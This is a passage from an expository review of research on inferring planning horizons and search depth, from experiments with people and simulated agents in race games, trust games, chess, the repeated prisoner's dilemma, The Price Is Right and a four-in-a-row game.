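If the double has only memorised these totals, the observer can expose her by changing the rules, as suggested for Rampal's trained players. He could, for example, announce a race to 11. But if the double derives her frontier values from the rules, for instance by imagining random play to the end, she will adapt too. An observer can therefore estimate k only by restricting the frontier values he considers.

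Economists have met a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice, the statistical study of series of choices with later consequences. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, 2002), which built on work by John Rust, showed that choices alone do not reveal both the payoffs and the discount factor of the people making them. Variation that affects the future but leaves present payoffs unchanged can help identify the discount factor. The race to 11 uses the same idea, since it changes what can happen later without changing the moves available now.

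A related result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that many combinations of goals and planning methods fit the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem. Both results support the conclusion that the observer has to bring in assumptions he cannot check against the opponent's moves alone, though neither is specifically about fixed horizons.

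### Learning search depth in board games

Carmel and Markovitch's M* method simulates an opponent's search, which requires knowing how the opponent searches. They wrote one algorithm that learns the opponent's search depth from his past moves and another that learns his depth and evaluation function together.

The second task is harder because different combinations of horizon and evaluation function can produce the same move. Suppose a chess player declines to take a defended pawn with her queen. She may have k = 2 and see that she would lose the queen, or she may have k = 1 and an evaluation function that subtracts points for a queen on an attacked square. To distinguish these cases, the observer needs a position where the defending piece cannot legally recapture because that would expose its own king. A player with k = 2 takes the pawn there, while the player with k = 1 still declines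 because her evaluation function counts the square as attacked.

Evaluation functions are often weighted sums of features such as material and mobility, so learning one usually means finding the weights. Donkers describes how Thomas Anantharaman tuned the weights of the chess program Deep Thought by comparing its preferences with moves by master-level players. Anantharaman found it hard to avoid local optima, where no small change improves the weights but better weights exist. An observer who doesn't know the search depth has to find the weights again for every depth he considers.

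In Carmel and Markovitch's experiments, the learner needed only a few examples to learn a model that agreed almost perfectly with a fixed opponent, provided its feature list included every feature the opponent used. *online papers* describes an earlier experiment in which the learner knew the opponent's features and improved its results by using the model it had inferred.

This is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable. The opponent searched to a fixed depth, did not change during the experiment, and used features that the learner already had. Close agreement on moves also does not guarantee that the learner has found the right depth, because a different depth with compensating weights may predict most of the same moves. M* needs only a correct prediction to choose the next move, but finding the right depth becomes important when the model has to predict play in unfamiliar positions.

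Donkers points out that a single game provides few observations, and suggests using them to adjust probabilities learned beforehand. After each move, the observer applies Bayes' rule and then moves only part of the way towards the answer:

new probability = (1 − γ) × old probability + γ × result of Bayes' rule

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary method. With γ = ½, the mistake at 2 in the race lowers the probability of k = 5 from 33 per cent to 19 per cent, rather than to 5 per cent as with γ = 1. A smaller γ makes the observer learn more slowly, but it protects him from ruling out a horizon because of one mistake and lets him revise his estimate if the opponent starts to look further ahead.

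Donkers used bao, an East African board game, to test a search method that uses probabilities of this kind. With imperfect knowledge of the opponent, the method sometimes did better than minimax, by a small but statistically significant margin.

### Estimating horizons in a trust game

When the opponent is a person, the observer usually has to infer their preferences and beliefs as well as their horizon. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) try to estimate all three from only ten rounds of play.

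In their trust game, an investor receives 20 units each round and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends everything, the trustee has 60 and can split it evenly by returning 30.

Hula and colleagues describe each player with three numbers:

- **Guilt**, written α, is 0, 0.4 or 1. A player's utility is her own payoff minus α times any amount by which it exceeds her partner's.
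- **Level** is how many times she reasons about what the other player thinks, as in level-k reasoning.
- **Planning horizon** is how many rounds she considers after the present one, which can be 0, 2 or 7. If k counts rounds and includes the present one, these are k = 1, 3 and 8.

The last round helps separate guilt from foresight, because there is no later round to plan for. A trustee who keeps all 60 gets a utility of 60 − 60α, while an even split gives her 30, so she prefers the even split only if α is above ½. If she was generous in the early rounds but keeps everything at the end, she was probably trying to attract larger investments.

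Hula and colleagues call it coaxing when a trustee returns more than a fair share to encourage the investor. In their simulations, a trustee with k = 8 and moderate guilt builds up trust this way before she begins to exploit it. A trustee with k = 3 tries the same thing but starts exploiting the investor too early, so she builds much less trust. The trustee with k = 8 can exploit an investor with k = 3 even if that investor reasons at a higher level than she does.

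Hula and colleagues estimate the three numbers by trying every combination for both players. For each combination, they compute the values of the available actions and convert them into probabilities with softmax. They then choose the combination that makes the observed game most likely. An exact calculation would be too slow for long horizons, so they divide each player's options into five categories and estimate their values with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Even at k = 3, their method was about 200 times faster than the exact calculation in earlier work.

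They use only three horizons because neighbouring ones lead to much the same play. They report that k = 8 captures the behaviour of horizons 5 to 10, and k = 3 that of horizons 2 to 4. The estimates therefore sort players into immediate, medium and long planners, but do not show exactly how many rounds each player considers.

Some players' horizons cannot be inferred from their actions. A level-0 trustee does not think that her returns will affect what the investor does next, so she gains nothing by planning and acts the same whether she plans over one round or ten. Hula and colleagues therefore set her horizon to 0.

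The model also assumes that every player thinks her partner plans as far ahead as she does. Players learn about each other's guilt during the game but never about each other's horizon or level, so a far-sighted investor who meets a short-sighted trustee can only attribute the trustee's behaviour to a lack of guilt or to chance. Hula and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation and explain that removing it would make the calculation far harder.

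### When the partner hides the horizon

Hula and colleagues tested the method on 2,025 simulated games with known parameter values. It recovered guilt very reliably and tended slightly to overestimate the trustee's level. Its largest error was in estimating horizons. When an investor with k = 8 played a trustee with k = 3, the method often estimated k = 3 for the investor too.

More data from the same pair might not help much in inferring the investor's horizon. An investor gains nothing by planning far ahead with a trustee who cannot keep up a long strategy, so far-sighted and near-sighted investors play much the same way. Trustees are less affected, because they mostly react to what the investor has just done.

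This matters for the results with real people. Hula and colleagues analysed 195 pairs from earlier experiments. The investors were all healthy, while the trustees came from four groups:

- strangers to the investor
- people whom the investor had met briefly beforehand
- people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often makes relationships unstable
- healthy people of lower socio-economic status, chosen to match those with the disorder

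Investors had significantly shorter estimated horizons with the last two groups than with strangers. Their estimated horizons with people they had met did not differ significantly from those with strangers.

Hula and colleagues conclude that trustees in the last two groups disrupted the investors' play and shortened their planning horizons. This is possible, since planning takes effort and investors may stop when it doesn't help. But the study's own simulations show that the method would produce shorter estimates even if the investors had kept planning just as far ahead. Having the same investors play a second game with a predictable partner could test this. If their horizons hadn't shortened in the first game, the estimates should recover in the second.

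Another difficulty is that all players share a single value of β, the softmax parameter. Adding up more rounds can increase the differences in value between actions, and with a fixed β, larger differences make choices more consistent. An erratic player may therefore look short-sighted. Hula and colleagues describe the horizon as a measure of "consistency of play", which seems a fair name for what they estimate, but consistency is broader than the number of rounds a person considers.

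The full model gives observed choices an average probability of about 0.31 for both investors and trustees, clearly better than the 0.2 expected from guessing among five options. An earlier model with a fixed horizon did almost as well for investors, at about 0.30, but barely better than chance for trustees. The two models also differ in their guilt levels and error rates, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from estimating the horizon.

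### Inferring goals and planning limits together

In the trust game, the observer knows roughly what the players might want. In other settings, he may have to infer a player's goal from a plan that fails. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The agent uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, and then cannot open the next one. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the agent never wanted the blue gem.

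In this model, the agent draws a random search budget, looks for a promising partial plan within that budget, carries it out, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted its moves and extends their plans only when necessary. This method inferred goals more accurately than standard inverse reinforcement learning and often needed far less computation.

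The agent estimates how far each position is from the goal, so it can head towards a gem that lies beyond the reach of its search. A planner who counted everything beyond her horizon as zero would have no reason to prefer one direction over another until the gem came within that horizon. An observer can therefore learn something about an agent's frontier value from the direction in which it sets off.

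Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly want to infer the goal, and they average over the budget. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the budget as well. They object to the usual practice of modelling poor choices as perfect ones plus noise. In their illustration, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star, which it prefers to a blue one. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A model based only on the true value of each route, plus some noise, has to predict the same choice in both mazes.

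In their model, the agent draws a new budget b before every move from a distribution pᵢ(b) that belongs to that agent or group. The probability of a move is then

P(a | s) = Σ pᵢ(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

where the sum covers all budgets and R stands for the rewards the agent is pursuing. Jacob and colleagues choose the distributions, and where necessary the rewards, that make the observed moves most likely. This differs from the calculation in the race, where the planner kept the same horizon throughout. Here a player may think hard about one move and hardly at all about the next.

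The calculation stays manageable if the agent uses an "anytime" method, which improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. To find out what an agent with a budget of 20 would do, the observer first has to compute the answers for budgets 1 to 19, so he doesn't need a separate calculation for each budget.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the model recovered these depths almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for a model that explained mistakes by noise alone. The noise model also showed no significant differences between agents with very different depths. However, the agents followed the planning rule that the model assumed, including the form of its frontier value. The test shows that the method works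 when its assumptions are correct, but people may not plan this way.

The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours for a listener to pick out. The budget here is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will interpret or choose words, so it measures level-k reasoning, not a horizon. According to the model, the least successful pairs took words literally and the more successful ones sometimes reasoned further. The model was no better than simpler ones at predicting which colour the speaker meant.

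### Estimating how much chess players search

The third test is the most relevant to horizons. Jacob and colleagues modelled human chess players as using Monte Carlo tree search, with the number of positions examined as the budget. They trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then estimated budgets from about 75,000 moves for which they knew the players' ratings and the time limits.

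| Model | Moves predicted correctly, per cent |
|---|---|
| Network alone, with no search | 42.06 |
| Same search budget for everyone | 43.64 |
| Different balance between the network's suggestions and search results for each rating group | 43.77 |
| Different search budget for each rating group | 44.17 |

Estimating a separate budget for each group improves prediction by only about half a percentage point over a common budget. But the estimates are larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with longer time limits, as one would expect if the budgets measure how much people search.

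The larger budgets inferred for stronger players may reflect better judgement of positions rather than more search. The model uses the same network to evaluate positions for everyone, although stronger players probably judge them better, and a good value at the search frontier can replace further search. The result for time limits is more convincing, because extra time lets a player search further but does not add to her knowledge of chess. However, people who choose slow games may differ from those who choose fast ones, so comparing the same players under both limits would be a better test.

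An estimate of a player's search budget does not determine how many moves ahead the player looks. Of two players who each examine 100 positions, one may follow a single line for many moves while the other checks many replies to the next move. Monte Carlo tree search allocates its budget during the search, so the budget alone does not fix the depth. To estimate the horizon k, an observer would have to replace this search with one that examines every line to a fixed depth, and then check which of the two predicts the player's moves better.

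## How far ahead people look in experiments

Most experiments on foresight test whether people think hard about nearby moves and very little about distant ones, and the evidence that they do is fairly good. There is much less evidence that each person has a single horizon k, partly because few experimenters have watched the same people in enough different positions to find out.

### Learning a race from the end

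Only one player can win a race game, as in Avoid 9, so a mistake can't be an act of generosity. In *Experience and Insight in the Race Game* (2010), Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexander Vostroknutov had people play a race to 15, adding 1, 2 or 3 at a time, and a race to 17, adding up to 4. As Mantovani reports, the players worked out one at a time which totals to leave their opponent, starting with the total nearest the end. In the race to 15, those totals are 11, then 7, then 3.

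This looks like a horizon that grows with experience, but k could also stay at 3 while the player's frontier values improve. A planner who uses naive lookahead with equal frontier values needs k = 3 to find 11 from every total within reach of it, k = 5 to find 7 and k = 7 to find 3. Once she learns that 11 is a good total to leave, she can treat it as the finish and find 7 by looking three moves ahead, and later find 3 in the same way.

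Other race experiments suggest that people learn patterns. Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, found that playing a short race to 6 first helped people in a race to 21. In *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff had chess players race to 100, adding at most 9 per turn in one version and at most 10 in the other. Both versions require about the same amount of lookahead, but the totals a player should leave the opponent are 10, 20, 30 and so on in the first and 1, 12, 23 and so on in the second. This small change greatly affected how well people played, and Mantovani points out that the multiples of 10 are easier to spot. An observer who inferred the players' horizons from their mistakes would get different answers in the two versions.

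### A small prize on the way to a large one

Players who do well only near the end of a race game may be looking a few moves ahead from wherever they are, or they may have worked back from the finish and given up after a few steps. Mantovani separated these explanations by adding a second prize partway through the race.

The subjects were 96 students at the University of Milan-Bicocca. In each game, two players started at 1 and took turns adding between 1 and 6, and whoever brought the total to 66 won 100 points. Half of the students could also win 30 points by bringing the total to 40. Everyone played eight games, each against a new opponent.

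To be sure of the large prize, a player has to leave the total at 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 59. To be sure of the small one, she has to leave it at 5, 12, 19, 26 and 33. The two sequences share no numbers, and if she takes the small prize, her opponent can then add 5 to reach 45 and go on to win the large one.

A player who works back from the large prize at 66 first learns to leave the total at 59, 52 and 45, so she should master the path to that prize before the path to the small one at 40. If she instead looks ahead from the current total, she should pursue the small prize first, because she sees 40 long before she sees 66.

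Most players did what the planner would do. In the first four games with two prizes, they missed more than 90 per cent of their early chances to get onto the path to 40, but only 45 per cent of their chances to leave 33. If players who can't see the right move choose at random, they miss it five times in six, so a 45 per cent error rate suggests that about half of them could not see far enough to find 33. Until the total passed 45, players missed the path to 66 about 80 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

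The main rival explanation is that a confident player understands both paths but takes the small prize because she expects her opponent to blunder afterwards. To test this, Mantovani let players privately claim a prize in advance. A correct claim earned one extra point for every place still to go, and a wrong one led to a fine. A confident player should therefore claim both prizes early. To claim only the small one, she would need an oddly precise belief about her opponent. At 37, for example, Mantovani calculates that she would have to put the chance of a blunder between 77 and 79 per cent. Players tended to claim the small prize earlier than the large one, which favours short foresight over confidence.

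Players' decision times support this. In the plain race, they spent about 10 seconds on each move until the total reached 40. Their time per move rose to about 30 seconds around 50, then fell back to 10 by 60. With two prizes, decision times also peaked between 20 and 40, and this peak was similar in height and length. On average, the subjects started thinking at the same distance from each prize, as a player with a constant horizon would.

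Mantovani estimates that most players looked two, three or four steps ahead. This range is approximate because a player can find the right total by luck, and because once one player stops making mistakes, the other has no chance to make any. By the last four games of the plain race, about 40 per cent of players made no recorded mistakes, but some of them may have faced opponents who gave them no chance to make any.

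The subjects didn't all have the same k. In *Limited backward induction*, Mantovani (2015) reports that a small fraction played close to equilibrium and that a few others tried to exploit their opponents' short foresight. His theory also allows each person's k to vary, assuming that people look further ahead when more is at stake and less far when the game is more complex.

### Making payoffs harder to read

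Mantovani and Paolo Crosetto tested the role of complexity with a twelve-stage centipede game. One group saw the usual tree, with every final payoff written on it. The second saw what they would get by stopping now and a rule for working out the later payoffs. The third saw the payoffs split into what each pass would cost the player who passed and what it would give the other player. All three groups had the same information and played for the same amounts.

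*Representation Effects in the Centipede Game* reports that people stopped later when the payoffs were harder to read. This is consistent with a player who plans fewer moves ahead but still knows that the pot grows. She passes because she places a high value on the positions at her horizon, and does not notice that her opponent is about to take. The third version also made the game look like a series of favours, which might have encouraged people to reciprocate. But it had no more effect than the second version, so reciprocity probably did not cause the change.

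Later stopping is still weak evidence of a shorter horizon. A player who sees the whole game may also pass if she thinks the new format has confused her opponent. In an earlier experiment by James Cox and Duncan James, players also had to calculate later payoffs for themselves, but they stopped sooner. Mantovani suggests that this game was already so complex and competitive that players gave up on the distant payoffs and took what they could get. On that account, complexity can change a player's frontier value as well as her horizon, and a k estimated from one display of a game may not apply to another display of it.

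### The third contestant on "The Price Is Right"

Laboratory subjects usually play for small amounts and may not try very hard. Contestants in the Showcase Showdown, on the American television programme *The Price Is Right*, compete for a place in a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. After one spin, a contestant can stop or spin again and add the two numbers. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches the final.

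Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues analysed 10,071 of these games from 1979 to 2021 in *High-stakes failures of backward induction*. They focused on the first two contestants because the third almost never has a real choice.

Suppose the first contestant spins 65. If she had only one opponent, she would win about 40 per cent of the time by stopping and 24 per cent by spinning again, because any second spin above 35 eliminates her. With two opponents, her chances are about 16 per cent if she stops and 18 per cent if she spins again. She should spin again, but a contestant who considers only the next player will stop. If each contestant's turn counts as one move, the contestant who stops has k = 2, and considering the whole game requires k = 3. The percentages leave out the cash bonuses for scoring exactly 100, which make a second spin slightly more attractive.

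The best strategy for the first contestant is to stop on 70 or more. Most decisions are easy, and first contestants got 93 per cent of them right. When the first spin was close to the threshold, they were right 73 per cent of the time, and nearly all their mistakes were stopping on 60 or 65. In a typical recent season, stopping on 60 cost them about $1,200 in expected winnings.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues first tried a quantal response model, in which worse mistakes are rarer. In the close decisions, first contestants spun again 22 percentage points less often than this model predicted. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers added a probability, which they estimated at 41 per cent, that a contestant thinks only about the next player.

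The most prominent alternative to limited foresight is omission bias, a tendency to mind a loss less when it results from doing nothing. It would also make contestants stop too early, because they would rather lose by stopping than by spinning and going over 100. The second contestant's choices help distinguish the two explanations. Only one player follows her, so k = 2 already covers the rest of the game and limited foresight can't affect her, but omission bias should affect her as much as it affects the first contestant. A model with omission bias instead of limited foresight underestimated by 11 percentage points how often second contestants would spin in close decisions. Adding omission bias to the limited-foresight model did not improve its fit in the main analysis, although it helped a little under some other assumptions, such as strong risk aversion.

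Two further explanations remain untested. Contestants who go first may underestimate how well the others will play, or overestimate their chance of beating two people in a row. Klein Teeselink and colleagues mention both and suggest an experiment that varies the number of opponents.

The estimate also changed greatly over the years.

| Seasons | Decisions consistent with considering only the next player, per cent |
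|---|---|
| 1979–80 to 1992–93 | 65 |
| 1993–94 to 2007–08 | 49 |
| 2008–09 to 2014–15 | 35 |
| 2015–16 to 2020–21 | 18 |

The contestants in each period were different people, so no individual's horizon grew. Later contestants could watch more old episodes and discuss the game online, and some may have learned to spin again on any score below 70, which requires no lookahead.

### Cooperating one round at a time

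Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) found an even shorter horizon in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their paper, *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined about 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments in which each game had a fixed probability δ of continuing after every round.

They found three types of player. Defectors nearly always defected. Strong and cautious cooperators both tended to cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after mutual defection. They were less predictable when the two players had made different choices. Strong cooperators usually cooperated in the first round, while cautious ones did so less often.

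Backhaus and Breitmoser then looked for preferences and beliefs that would explain what the cooperators did. To measure foresight, they assumed that players act as if the probability of another round were δˣ, where δ is the true probability. If x is 1, players weigh the future correctly, and the higher x is, the less weight they give it. The best estimate of x was 100, the highest value they allowed. If δ is 0.9, a player with x = 100 acts as if the probability were about 0.00003, so in effect she has k = 1.

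A planner with k = 1 who cares only about her own payoffs defects, so something else must explain the cooperation. The model that fitted best combined short foresight with a dislike of unequal payoffs. Its estimates imply that a player subtracts 0.82 times the difference in payoffs from her own when she comes out ahead, and 0.14 times the difference when she falls behind. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defector then values her 5 at 5 − 0.82 × 5 = 0.9, and a lone cooperator values her 0 at −0.14 × 5 = −0.7. Cooperating is therefore the better reply to cooperation (3 against 0.9), while defecting is still the better reply to defection (1 against −0.7). Each player wants to match the other's move, and uses the previous round to predict it.

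The model also assumes that cooperators believe they are playing someone of their own type. With only four parameters, it got 93 per cent of the way from random guessing to a perfect fit for experienced cooperators. A version without short foresight got 74 per cent of the way.

The fit is impressive, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the estimate of k = 1. First, the model varies how much weight players give to the whole future. It does not include a player who considers exactly two rounds and ignores the rest. Second, its values for the four outcomes may reflect more than fairness. As shown earlier, a planner with k = 1 who puts a high enough value on keeping her opponent cooperative will cooperate with tit-for-tat, even if she cares only about money. Backhaus and Breitmoser acknowledge that their values implicitly include what players expect from later rounds. If so, those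 players are using a frontier value, not ignoring the future.

Players also took some account of how long the game was likely to last, since fewer were defectors and more were strong cooperators when δ was higher. A person who considered only the present round would have no reason to respond to δ. Perhaps people think about the future when they choose a strategy at the start and then follow it without looking ahead again.

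In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) return to the same 12 experiments but no longer list short foresight among their main results. They find the same three types, compare the players' strategies to fixed rules, and conclude that the strategies can't be explained as responses to expected payoffs. If people follow rules like these, their moves from round to round reveal little about any planning horizon k.

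### Expecting to choose badly later

In all these games, a player may choose badly because she misjudges her opponent. Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, removed that possibility by having people make a series of investment decisions alone.

Each subject began with a dollar. She could first withdraw any part of it at a known return, leaving the rest in an investment that would turn out well or badly. Once she learned the outcome, she could accept the investment's return or exchange it for a fixed alternative. Suppose withdrawing pays 1.5 times the amount, the investment pays 3 times or 0.2 times, and the alternative pays exactly the amount invested. If the investment turns out badly, she should take the alternative, so it should not matter to her whether the low return is 0.2 or 0.8.

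Chakraborty and Kendall gave each subject twenty versions of this problem with different returns and probabilities. They left out the roughly 10 per cent of subjects who often chose the smaller amount at the second decision. The others rarely made that mistake, yet about 60 per cent of subjects changed how much they invested when the low return changed. They also invested less than in equivalent lotteries with no second decision. They showed almost no sign of learning, although they kept making the right choice at the second decision.

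The subjects responded to both the low return and the probabilities, which doesn't fit the simplest fixed-horizon planners. A planner with k = 2 who solves the visible game ignores the low return. With k = 1 and a frontier value of zero, she withdraws the whole dollar. Rampal's rule, which takes the midpoint between the best and worst possible payoffs, would make her respond to the low return but not to the probabilities.

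Chakraborty and Kendall compared the rational model with five others. In the best one, a subject expects her later self to make mistakes, especially when the two payoffs are close together. If she thinks she'll accept the return of 0.2 by mistake one time in four, the bad outcome is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 to her instead of 1, so she invests less. Her forecast is too pessimistic, since she hardly ever makes that mistake. A model with the same chance of a mistake at every decision came second.

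In a three-period version, subjects again responded to returns they should have ignored, but the irrelevant return in the last period affected them less than in the two-period problem. Most models fitted better when they gave less weight to later periods, even though subjects received all the money at the same time. According to the estimates, about 90 per cent of subjects forecast their own choices imperfectly and about 70 per cent gave later payoffs too little weight. These results suggest that foresight fades gradually, whereas a fixed-horizon model assumes that it stops at a definite point.

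The experiment rules out several common frontier values, but not short horizons in general. Chakraborty and Kendall note that with at most three periods, every payoff may have been within the subjects' horizons, so the experiment may not reveal what people do with payoffs beyond them. The result also depends on the frontier value. A planner with k = 1 who imagines random choices after her first decision would respond to the low return and to the probabilities, just as the subjects did. She would differ from the best-fitting model only in expecting a mistake half the time, however large the loss.

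### Search that follows the promising lines

The games described so far are simple enough for an experimenter to solve. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied planning in a harder game, a relative of noughts and crosses, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to think through.

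Their model of a player works as follows:

1. It scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, each with its own weight. The score includes some random noise, and the model overlooks some of the patterns on each move, as an inattentive person might.
2. It lists the possible moves, discards those with low scores and finds the line of play that looks best for both sides.
3. It adds replies at the end of that line, scores the new positions and works back to see whether another line now looks better.
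4. It repeats the last step until it stops at a random point, then makes the move that looks best.

This is a selective search of the kind Simon described, and it has no fixed horizon. The model may follow one line for several moves and drop another after a single move. Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the best line in the finished search, so the depth can change between positions even if the player's parameters stay the same.

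The model was fitted separately to each of 40 people who played against one another. The fitting estimated each person's weights, noise level, rate of oversights, cut-off for discarding moves and search size. The fitted model correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves not used in the fitting, on a board with 36 squares. A comparison with 22 alternatives showed that the model needed the search, the pattern scores and the oversights to predict people's choices well.

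Researchers can't fully separate deep search from good judgement of positions using moves alone, so van Opheusden and colleagues also looked at what people did while thinking. People took longer over moves where the model built a larger search tree, with an average correlation of 0.35 between predicted and actual times. In a smaller eye-tracking experiment, ten people tended to look at the squares the model considered, with an average correlation of 0.54. These results are hard to explain if people only recognise good positions without looking ahead, though they don't prove that people search in exactly this way.

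Planning depth increased with practice. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights account for 46. Their scoring of positions did not improve. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, and their scoring of positions improved too.

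In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and their estimated depth was greater when they had more time. They did not play any better, however. In the model, this is because they had a higher rate of oversights in the slower games. The time limit varied at random from one game to the next for each person, so differences between players can't explain the change in depth.

For most participants, the best-fitting depth was between 4 and 6, which is more than people report when describing their own thinking and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against reading this depth as a concrete plan for the next 4 to 6 moves. Noise builds up along each line, so the model plans later moves only loosely. It also often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, which a person might not do. Comparisons between players or sessions are therefore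 more reliable than the absolute depths.

The main remaining doubt is whether people use patterns that the model doesn't include. If a person learned to value such a pattern, the model's estimate of their search depth might rise even if they searched no deeper. The increase in depth appears in several versions of the model, and the fitting procedure can distinguish better weights from deeper search for the patterns the model does include. Van Opheusden and colleagues accept that no test can rule out every pattern they haven't thought of.

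People who are new to a game seem to look much less far ahead. Katherine Collins and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, asked more than 1,000 people about 121 board games, most of which they had never seen. Some participants judged how fair or enjoyable a game would be before playing it. A model that simulates a few quick games, in which each side pursues simple aims without deep search, matched these judgements better than models of expert play. Someone who thinks this way may use a very short horizon to choose each imagined move and still imagine the game many moves ahead. A single horizon k would then describe how she chooses moves, but not how she forms her opinion of the game.

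### Does a person keep the same horizon?

The figure of 41 per cent from *The Price Is Right* could mean that 41 per cent of contestants always consider only the next player, or that every contestant does so 41 per cent of the time. Klein Teeselink and colleagues can't tell which, because they see only one decision from each person. Two decisions per person would be enough to tell, because 41 per cent of people would consider only the next player both times in the first case, but only 17 per cent would in the second if the two decisions were independent.

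Some evidence supports lasting differences in how far ahead people look. McKinney and Van Huyck's estimates of how deeply people reasoned in Nim helped predict who would win harder games. In four-in-a-row, people estimated to look further ahead were stronger players. But these differences could last without anyone having a fixed horizon k. One person may look further than another in most positions, while both look further when the choices are few or the stakes are high.

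Other evidence suggests that a person's planning horizon can change. The same people searched more deeply in four-in-a-row when they had more practice or more time. Players in Avoid 9 also improved with practice, and investors' estimated horizons in the trust game varied with their partners, but neither result necessarily reflects a change in foresight.

A constant k is therefore most plausible when one person plays one familiar game at a steady pace over a short period. Otherwise, it seems safer to give each person a range of horizons, as Jacob and colleagues did when they let a player's search budget vary from move to move.

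A stricter test would give the same people several games that require looking different numbers of steps ahead to find the right move, with rules new enough that nobody could rely on memory. Klein Teeselink and colleagues suggest adding opponents, which would be one way to do this. With three players still to come instead of two, the first contestant should need a higher score before she stops, but if she has k = 2, she will stop at the same score as before.
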